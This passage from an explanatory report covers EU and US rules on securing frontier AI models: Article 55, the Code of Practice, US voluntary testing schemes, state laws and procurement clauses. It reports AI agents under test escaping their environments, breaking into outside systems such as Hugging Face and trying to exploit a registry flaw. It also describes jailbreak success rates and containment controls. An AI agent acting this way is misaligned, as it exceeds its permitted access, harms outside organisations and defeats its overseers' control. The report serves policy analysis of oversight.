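Article 55 requires the developer to test the model by recognised methods, including adversarial testing (attacking the model to find its weaknesses). The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from the model's development, release or use. It must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must also provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

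Recital 115, one of the explanatory notes that courts use to interpret the Act, treats protection of the weights and protection against misuse as parts of the last of these duties. It mentions accidental leaks and theft of the model, but also "circumvention of safety measures", which would include jailbreaks. It suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and data with both digital and physical access controls.

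However, Article 55 does not specify what counts as "adequate", so a developer reading only that article would not know whether to guard against amateur hackers or foreign intelligence services.

### The Code of Practice, step by step

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice answers some of these questions. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last deals with systemic risk. Suppose a developer that has signed the Code is training a model that may turn out to be very good at hacking.

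The developer first writes a framework, a plan for assessing and limiting the serious risks of its models. It must complete the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy. During training, the developer runs lighter tests at points chosen in advance, such as each time the compute used doubles.

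Next, the developer identifies the risks. It must always consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; hacking; and large-scale harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for others. It then studies each risk by running tests, consulting experts and modelling how harm could occur. Qualified outside evaluators must take part unless the model is demonstrably as safe as one already assessed, or the developer has searched and found nobody suitable.

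The developer sorts the results into risk tiers that it writes itself. For hacking, a model in a low tier might explain known flaws, while one in a high tier might break into a well-defended company network without help. The developer must define the tiers by capabilities it can measure, and at least one tier must lie beyond what the model can do now. It also decides which level of risk is acceptable, with a margin for error. If the risk is too high, the developer must not go ahead until it has reduced it.

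This resembles the self-written plans that Kunreuther and Heal describe, and developers can adapt their tiers as the technology changes. But a developer racing competitors has a reason to set lenient tiers, so the result depends heavily on how closely the AI Office reviews the plans.

For a model in a high tier, the developer adds safety mitigations, the Code's term for safeguards against misuse and other harmful behaviour. The Code's examples include filtering training data, training the model to refuse, checking requests and answers, and opening access in stages, beginning with vetted users. The safeguards must withstand attempts to jailbreak or retrain the model.

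Security mitigations protect the model itself. The developer first sets a security goal, specifying the attackers it intends to keep out. These must include outside attackers who don't work for a state, disloyal insiders, and any other attackers the developer expects, given how capable its models are. The Code doesn't expressly require protection against foreign intelligence services, the hardest attackers to keep out. A developer could argue that it expects no interest from them, though that would be hard to defend if its model were very capable.

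To meet its goal, the developer keeps a register of every device that holds the weights, encrypts the weights, limits who can access them and screens staff. It also hires outsiders to attack its defences. ASIS, an association of security professionals, notes that the protection must last throughout the model's lifecycle and include physical security as well as network security.

The security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than some model whose weights anyone can download. This is sensible, because a thief would gain little that they couldn't already download. On the British institute's hacking tests, open-weight models are only months behind closed ones, so a closed model might become exempt within a year of its release. Its owner would presumably still protect it for commercial reasons.

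The developer then puts its evidence into a model report, which explains what the model can do, how the developer tested it, which safeguards it has and why the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer must give the AI Office the report by the day of release. A developer acting in good faith can send an interim version and finish the full one up to 15 working days later. The AI Office does not have to approve the report, so the Code does not require a licence to release a model.

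### When something goes wrong

The Code also turns "without undue delay" into deadlines. They run from the time when the developer learns that its model was involved.

| Incident | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

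The developer sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then a final report within 60 days of the resolution. The law firm act legal notes in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that filing a report does not count as an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason not to report.

Euractiv notes that the law does not make entirely clear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. OpenAI told the AI Office when its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, in July 2026. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the company did not report an earlier episode in which its agents used RubyGems, a public software registry. Independent researchers made that episode public in September and said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said it could not confirm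 this and described the agents' tasks as harmless. Euractiv suggests that the company may be reading the reporting duty narrowly.

Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required a report on the Hugging Face break-in but may not require one for future incidents. A five-day deadline achieves little if the developer alone judges whether the deadline has begun to run. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies generally decide how, when and what to report after such breakouts.

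### What signing changes

The Commission's list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The large Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, were also missing.

Meta must still comply with Article 55, even though it refused to sign the Code. The duties bind every developer of a model in the class, and signing affects only how a developer proves that it has met them. A signatory can point to the Code, while any other company must show the Commission that its own means of complying are adequate. The Commission warns in its guidelines that such a company may face more questions and requests for access.

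Signing the Code doesn't guarantee that the Commission will find a company compliant. Article 55 reserves the stronger benefit of a presumption of conformity for companies that follow a harmonised standard, a European standard written at the Commission's request. Breaking a commitment under the Code isn't an offence in itself. The Commission would have to show a breach of the Act, although it can consider the company's commitments when it sets a fine.

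### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

Under the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), only the Commission can enforce these duties, so a developer deals with one regulator instead of 27 national ones. The Commission can demand documents and information from the developer. If these are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access through a programming interface or to the source code. It can then ask the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.

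The Commission can enforce these requests with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, far more than the $1 million cap in California's SB 53. The Commission can fine a company for breaching its duties, giving misleading answers, refusing access to a model or ignoring an order to act. The company has a right to respond before it is fined and can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

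Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, considers market restriction one of the Act's strongest tools, but he told Soares (2026) for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that a developer can easily get around it by saying that it has shut the model down and now uses a different one. A recall would also come too late for a model with open weights. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the legal powers are sufficient but that the AI Office lacks resources, technical expertise and political backing.

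On August 24, 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models, with extra questions on Article 55 for those whose models pose a systemic risk. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such developers, interprets the requests as the end of a cooperative period in which companies could prepare. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could bring it information that developers leave out of their reports.

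### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The first real test of these powers concerns the summer's break-ins, in which AI agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic got into the systems of outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to the Euronews report that Constantin (2026) summarises in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the office's requests to developers covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. One security question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

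On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. The investigations could begin in December or be delayed until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission also wanted to know whether the break-ins had affected any organisations based in the EU. Its spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. As of December 6, the Commission had announced no formal investigation or fine.

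### Does the Act cover testing before release?

The companies' best defence may be that the Act doesn't apply to tests. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity on a model before its release, and Recital 25 extends the exclusion to product-oriented testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment when a product reaches the market, and that using its powers on unreleased models therefore raises "complex interpretive questions".

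The Commission, by contrast, told Soares that the duties run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Parts of the Act support this view. Article 55 covers risks from a model's "development" as well as its release and use. Recital 114 requires evaluations "in particular prior to its first placing on the market", which would make little sense if the duties began only at release.

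The two sets of provisions are consistent if the duties apply only once a model goes on sale but then also cover what its developer did earlier. On that reading, the Commission could examine the pre-release testing of any model that a company later sold. It could also act if the tested model was a new version of one already on the market, because its guidelines treat later versions from the same pre-training run as one model. It would be much harder for the Commission to act on a model that was never released. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That theory works only if the Commission's broad view is correct or the incidents are linked to a model on sale.

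Article 2(8) also has its own exception, for testing "in real world conditions". The Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. An agent that accidentally escapes and breaks into another company's servers fits this definition poorly, even though it is acting in the real world.

Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, argues that the Act can apply to a system that a company doesn't sell, once the company deploys it for its own use or people in the EU use its output. In its view, Article 2(8) exempts only work done before any deployment, internal or external. The Commission supports part of this argument in its FAQ, which states that a model can fall under the rules if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product for others, or that affect people's rights in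 the EU. An engineer's daily use of an unreleased model to write a product's code might qualify, but a one-off hacking test probably would not.

If the narrow reading prevails, a developer could avoid Article 55 by keeping its most dangerous model inside the company, even if the model harmed outsiders during a test. Other laws might still apply. Gori mentions the EU's Product Liability Directive, which gives manufacturers a possible defence if a product escaped their control unintentionally. He asks whether an unintentional escape should be enough for an AI developer to use this defence, or whether regulators should examine what the developer did to prevent it. Pandit wants regulators to specify in advance what they could demand, such as cutting a model's internet access until its developer fixes the safety problem.

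## What does the United States require of AI developers?

The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU's Article 55. Congress has passed no general law on the security of AI models, and Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110, which had required developers to report their safety tests. The federal government now has voluntary arrangements with the largest developers. The binding rules written specifically for frontier models come from the states, mainly California.

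| Arrangement | Whom it covers | Does it bind developers? | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Developers that choose to take part | No | None |
| CAISI testing agreements | Companies that signed one | No | None |
| White House Accord | Six companies | No | None |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Yes, since January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation |
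| New York's RAISE Act | Mostly the same developers | From January 1, 2027 | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |

### Executive Order 14409

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump's order of June 2, 2026, binds federal agencies rather than companies. For example, it gave CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, 30 days to issue binding directives on protecting civilian agencies' own computers. Section 3 covers frontier models and makes developers' participation voluntary at every step.

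The process starts with a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack, which the Treasury, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) must maintain. These agencies also set the score at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role.

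Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* criticises both the classified benchmark and the director's final say. An EU developer can estimate before training whether its model will cross the compute threshold, but an American developer has to ask the government, which shares its assessments "as appropriate". The secrecy has some justification, because foreign spies would learn from a published benchmark which hacking skills worry the NSA, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on it. But outsiders can't check whether the US threshold is sensible, or whether the NSA treats two competitors alike.

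Once a model qualifies, its developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". News reports often describe this, slightly inaccurately, as 30 days before public release. If a developer plans to give a model to selected banks and hospitals on October 31 and to everyone else on November 30, government access could begin on October 1, which is 60 days before public release. The order sets no period for a developer that releases straight to the public. The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could offer only two days.

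The government and the developer can then choose the trusted partners together. The aim is to give defenders of important systems time to find and fix flaws in those systems before attackers have the same tool.

Section 3 of the order does not let officials delay a release or order a fix if their tests find problems. Section 3(c) specifies that the section does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, but it does not ban licensing. Congress could still create a licence by statute, and section 5 leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. Ten days after signing the order, the administration used one of those powers, export control, against two Anthropic models.

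*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, nevertheless describes the order as a significant change. It calls the arrangement "voluntary in form" but notes that the order sets up benchmarks and a review period, and that the administration had not previously engaged directly with testing frontier models before release. A later president or Congress that wanted compulsory reviews could build on those benchmarks and that review period.

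Section 4 directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing hacking, identity fraud and wire fraud laws, which apply to everyone. These laws are better suited to criminals who misuse a model than to developers who lose control of one. The main hacking statute generally requires intent to gain access, which would be hard to prove against a company whose test agent escaped by accident.

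### The unpublished framework

The order gave agencies 60 days to write the details of the voluntary scheme, a deadline that the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* calculates as August 1, 2026. On August 4, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and several smaller companies went to Washington to review the text. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the White House had no plans to publish it and that only companies that chose to take part would learn the details. She could not confirm whether the text was final. Two days later, Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, wrote that the meeting had produced a new voluntary framework and described complaints from smaller developers.

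The public therefore knows the outline in the order but not how a company applies, what officials do with a model once they have it, or what happens if they and the developer disagree about the results. Recent releases give some idea of the practice, since developers were already cooperating with the government before the framework existed. Forlini reports that the government worked closely with OpenAI before the launch of GPT-5.6 on July 9, and that Google gave officials early access to a hacking-focused model, 3.5 Flash Cyber.

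The administration has not clearly explained the secrecy. Forlini mentions national security and a wish to avoid outside comment as possible reasons. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to governing such an important technology by "secret, voluntary rules".

National security is a good reason to hide the benchmark's questions, but a much weaker reason to hide the application procedure. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 27 other organisations made this distinction in an open letter to Trump on September 9 (ARI, 2026). They accepted that the government might withhold some parts of the framework, but asked it to publish the standards, requirements, structure and operating details. The signatories ranged from the left-leaning Center for American Progress to Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns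 for smaller government.

The letter argues that a framework known only to the largest companies could entrench them and hurt small and open-source developers, and that members of Congress writing their own AI rules need to see what the administration has already built. It also warns that early access could give the government power to keep a model from the public. The order grants no such power, but officials who have spent a month testing a model would know a lot more about when to use their export-control powers against it.

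Secrecy also makes the framework less useful as a legal standard. McDermott had warned that courts might treat it as the standard of care for a reasonable developer. But a victim's lawyer can hardly argue that a company failed to meet a framework the lawyer has never read, unless a court orders someone to produce it.

Five Democratic senators complained about the administration's "opaque standards" in a letter on the day of the August meeting (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Two months later, the framework was still secret and Democrats were still asking for answers, according to Gold's *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026).

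### Models outside the framework

A voluntary American scheme has little influence over foreign developers. The makers of DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, the two Chinese open-weight models that the British institute tested, have no evident reason to give the NSA access a month before release. Once such a model is online, American officials can download it like anyone else and measure how well it hacks. They could also designate it as a covered frontier model, but this would not make the weights any harder to get.

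The framework also leaves out several kinds of model. Its benchmark measures hacking, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping to design a pathogen would not qualify. The access period is counted back from a planned release, so a model that a developer keeps for its own staff has no access period. The order does not mention retesting a model that becomes better at hacking after release because its users have connected it to better tools.

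Covering only the models that are best at hacking keeps the burden on developers small. Most developers never have to deal with the NSA, and the few that do have large legal and security teams. The gap for open-weight models matters most for giving defenders a head start, because defenders get no warning before attackers have the model too.

### CAISI's testing agreements

CAISI tests models under separate agreements that predate the order. Its predecessor signed the first two in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic, for access to major new models before and after their release. In May 2026 CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

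Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with some safeguards reduced or removed. This lets testers measure the model's underlying ability, such as whether it could break into a company network if it didn't refuse. A separate test with the safeguards on shows how hard that ability is to access. A developer needs both results because weak safeguards matter much more on a model that can hack than on one that can't.

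The count of 40 doesn't show how thorough the evaluations were or whether they changed any release. CAISI can report a problem to the developer, but it can't fine the company or make it delay a release. Its agreements cover a wider range of dangers than the NSA's benchmark, including biological and chemical weapons, so they address some of what the order leaves out.

CAISI doesn't need an agreement to test open-weight models. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models. Under a common jailbreak, the most secure of them complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. An American developer with such a result could have changed its model before release, but this evaluation could only warn DeepSeek's users.

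### The White House Accord

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that models under test had escaped their test environments. The administration responded with an industry pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on September 29 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

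*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. For example, when a company tests a hacking agent on a closed network, the first layer is the controls themselves, such as a blocked internet connection and an alarm that goes off if the agent tries to get out. In the second layer, an internal team checks that the block and the alarm work, and that engineers repair them if they don't. In the third, an independent outside auditor makes its own assessment. In the fourth, an independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they found.

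The controls should cover hacking, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from getting into other systems in unintended ways. They mainly concern what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended. Mascellino lists no commitment to protect model weights from theft, so a company could probably keep every promise in the Accord and still have weights that are easy to steal.

The Accord has no penalty for noncompliance. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. According to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who signed the Accord, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

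At first it had no deadlines either. The White House task force that oversees it adopted a charter in mid-October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, and met the six companies on December 3. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates they agreed:

| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
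| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

These dates make the promises easier to check, since on January 1 anyone can ask each company who its auditor is. But a company can meet the second commitment by signing a contract, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The auditors may also have little to audit against at first, because the minimum standards aren't due until a month after the companies hire them. The board committees are supposed to review compliance by the day the standards are due, but this is only an aim, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline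 for external auditor*.

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the Accord as "nonbinding". That is true of the document itself, but other laws could give its promises some force. A listed company could face a lawsuit for misleading investors if it told them it had working controls when it knew it didn't. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own published safety framework, so a signatory that copied the Accord's controls into that framework would be legally bound to keep them.

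### The blocked Senate bill

On the day of the signing, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, asked the Senate to pass a bill for mandatory reviews, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, objected, according to Warner's office, as reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). Because the Senate never voted, the episode doesn't show how many senators would have supported the bill.

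House leaders were not in a hurry to legislate either. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported that Speaker Mike Johnson attended the White House event and promised "steady hands" but no legislation. Warner said he would keep pushing, though he did not expect Congress back before the midterm elections on November 3.

Another Warner bill, the Secure AI Act, would go further than the executive order. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, developers would have to give the government access to covered frontier models, but would not need its approval to release them. The NSA's director would send developers guidance, but they would not have to fix the problems that tests found.

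Such a law would require developers to take the test, which is voluntary under the current order. A developer that ignored a written warning from the NSA would also have a weaker defense if a victim later sued it for negligence. The bill would not help with foreign models whose developers stay outside American jurisdiction, and an agency with too few testers could make little use of the extra access.

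### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 1, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. By the rule of thumb from the previous section, training a model with 500 billion weights on 40 trillion tokens of text would take about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so the model would be covered. Training after the main run also counts toward the threshold.

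The heaviest duties fall on large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must occur in one of a few ways, such as through expert-level help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The definition excludes most fraud and abuse, however common.

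The framework must describe how the developer protects "unreleased model weights" from tampering and theft, whether by outsiders or its own staff. The law sets no minimum level of protection, so a developer could comply by describing modest defences and maintaining them. Failing to follow the framework is itself a violation. That gives the developer a reason to promise less, although customers, journalists and rivals can read the framework and compare it with those of other companies.

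When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessment and say how far outside evaluators took part. It must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally. SB 53 covers internal use more clearly than the EU's AI Act, whose application to models that never go on sale is disputed. The law also protects employees from retaliation for reporting serious dangers, which matters because state officials otherwise can't see much of what happens inside an AI company.

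California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft of a model's weights counts as an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer would not have to report that a foreign intelligence service had copied its model unless someone was hurt as a result. A signatory of the EU's Code of Practice would have to report the same theft within five days. California's definition would probably also exclude an escaped test agent that broke into another company without injuring anyone, unless the agent had deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

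Only the state's attorney general can seek the fines, which apply to large developers. The $1 million maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold and 0.01% for one with $10 billion in revenue, compared with the EU's maximum of 3%. Fines for repeated violations would add up, and a public finding that a company broke its own safety rules might harm it more than the fine.

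Whether a company has broken SB 53 can depend on the wording of its own framework. In an early complaint, in February 2026, The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable at hacking, and the group said the company's framework required extra safeguards at that level, which OpenAI had not put in place. OpenAI denied any violation, saying the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also work by itself for long periods. Private groups can't bring a case under the law, and an attorney general who did would have to dispute OpenAI's interpretation of its own framework.

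### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025. Later amendments brought it close to SB 53, with the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. It does not take effect until January 1, 2027.

New York will require developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. A company that operates in both states will in practice have to meet the shorter deadline. New York's act also sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to assess large developers and publish annual reports. The office could matter more than the higher fine for repeat violations, because a regulator with its own staff can compare companies' frameworks and identify those that lack substance.

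More states may follow. In May 2026, Illinois lawmakers passed Senate Bill 315, which covers transparency and accountability for the largest models, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Each new law could add its own definitions and deadlines. This is a burden even for large developers, and one reason some of them would prefer a single federal rule.

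## What must a model meet before a government buys it?

Governments can set security requirements as customers as well as lawmakers. An agency can write its requirements into a contract without a new statute, and a company agrees to them by signing. A company that lied about its security may lose the contract and face a suit under the False Claims Act, an anti-fraud law that lets the US government recover three times its losses.

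Government purchasing rules can improve security for private customers too. A developer that has built secure servers to win federal work has little reason to run less secure ones for banks. A bank that can't inspect those servers can at least ask whether the government has approved them. But the improvements don't always carry over. Anthropic, for example, offers national security agencies separate models, called Claude Gov, with different safeguards from those its ordinary customers get.

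### Approving the cloud service

Most federal agencies use AI models through a cloud service, which generally needs an authorisation under FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program. The provider documents its defences, such as encryption, login checks and activity logs. An outside assessor, whom the provider usually picks and pays despite the conflict of interest, tests them. An agency then decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and other agencies can reuse the documents and test results. Services that handle more sensitive data must meet more security controls, with about 400 required at the highest level, FedRAMP High.

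The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, adds its own impact levels. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Claude received FedRAMP High and the department's impact levels 4 and 5 in June 2025, the highest levels for sensitive but unclassified information. Anthropic also obtained a Top Secret clearance for its facilities after 18 months of vetting.

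These approvals mainly concern the servers and the people who run them. The approvals make it harder for an intruder to read an agency's questions or copy the weights. Under FedRAMP's long-standing incident procedure, a provider has one hour to report a suspected break-in. But NIST wrote the underlying controls for computer systems in general, and they don't measure how easily a user can jailbreak a model.

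### Military systems

The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) adapts the military's ordinary security process to AI. Suppose a supply office wants an assistant that predicts which spare parts each base will need. The office first rates how much harm a leak, false data and an outage would each cause. It then consults tables that match attacks on AI, such as poisoned training data, with defences. Finally, an authorising official decides whether the system is safe enough to use.

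The guide also recommends reviewing the ratings as the system's outputs change. In this example, thousands of harmless delivery records could together reveal where troops are about to go, so the assistant's answers might need more protection than the records it was built on.

The guide covers systems that contractors run for the department, but most of it is advice. Each office chooses the measures it considers appropriate and feasible, and the guide does not apply to systems already in operation. However, an official's authorisation is mandatory. An office that departs from the standard controls must record this in its security plan and track any risk it leaves open. An official can therefore still accept a weak defence, but must do so in writing.

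Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it buys, covering dangers such as theft, tampering, poisoned data and disloyal staff. Unlike FedRAMP, the section expressly covers model weights. Contractors have no new duty under it until the Pentagon turns the framework into contract terms. Section 1532 orders the department to keep AI from the Chinese developer DeepSeek off its systems.

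### Civilian purchases

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, issues the main instructions for civilian agencies. Its memo M-25-22, from April 2025, tells agencies to buy American AI where they can and to avoid depending on one vendor. Their contracts must also bar vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without permission. A second memo, M-26-04, from December 2025, carries out Trump's order against "woke AI" by requiring contract terms on truthfulness and ideological neutrality, which concern a model's outputs more than its security against attack.

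The General Services Administration (GSA) spent much of 2026 writing a standard AI clause for its own contracts. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the agency issued the clause around October 1 as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect without formal rulemaking. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on October 19, and contracting officers may add it to existing ones. GSA can withdraw it without going through Congress.

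Much of the clause protects government data. Hosting and support companies may see it only as far as the contract requires. The protection extends to "government usage context", meaning information that is generated by an agency's use of the AI and reveals something about the agency's work. For example, a vendor's logs might show that one office asked 300 questions about a single shipping company, which would suggest an investigation even if each question were harmless on its own.

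Vendors must also tell the government within seven days about any material change that significantly weakens a model's safety guardrails, increases its bias or makes its answers less truthful. The government may run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness and safety, and may stop using the model at any time. If it ends a contract because the vendor failed, the vendor is liable for the cost of removing the model, up to 25% of the value of the order.

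A contractor need not pass the foreign-control rules on to the makers of a fully open model, who publish its weights, code and training data. This exception doesn't cover open-weight models released without the code and data. The distinction makes some sense for security, since an outsider can search published training data for poison but can't easily find a hidden trigger in the weights. Its practical effect is uncertain, because the clause generally passes duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data, which excludes a developer whose downloaded model runs on somebody else's machines.

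### What vendors objected to

Earlier drafts were much broader. The March version would have overridden the vendor's own licence terms on AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026). Those terms normally include limits on how customers may use the vendor's model. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* places the March version just after the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic".

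In June, GSA revised the draft to protect trade secrets and give vendors a chance to fix problems before losing a contract (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). The revision drew more than 75 comments. Palantir, which sells software that runs other companies' models, called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for models it doesn't control, and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia worried that the duties would instead fall on publishers of open models who never see government data. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports these objections, along with a letter from more than 230 companies arguing that closed models are not inherently safe either.

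The objections had some effect. The final clause no longer covers AI that a contractor uses only internally, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. It also drops most of the language on "unbiased AI principles", a change that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar, greeted with "Hallelujah". But the government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said this could become code for refusing to work with a company (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). Officials can define such content as they like, so vendors can't prepare for this test as they can for a jailbreak test.

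### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The biggest dispute over an AI purchase so far was about how the buyer could use the model. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine kills without meaningful human control.

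In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put similar wording in all its AI contracts. On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the company's concerns "understandable", and gave it until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions.

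Amodei refused on February 26. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving some agencies six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. On its face, the ban meant an airline that carried troops could not use Claude to answer passengers' emails. The formal designation followed on March 3. The next morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the risk memo, emailed Amodei about new contract language, saying, "I think we are very close here."

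### The arguments

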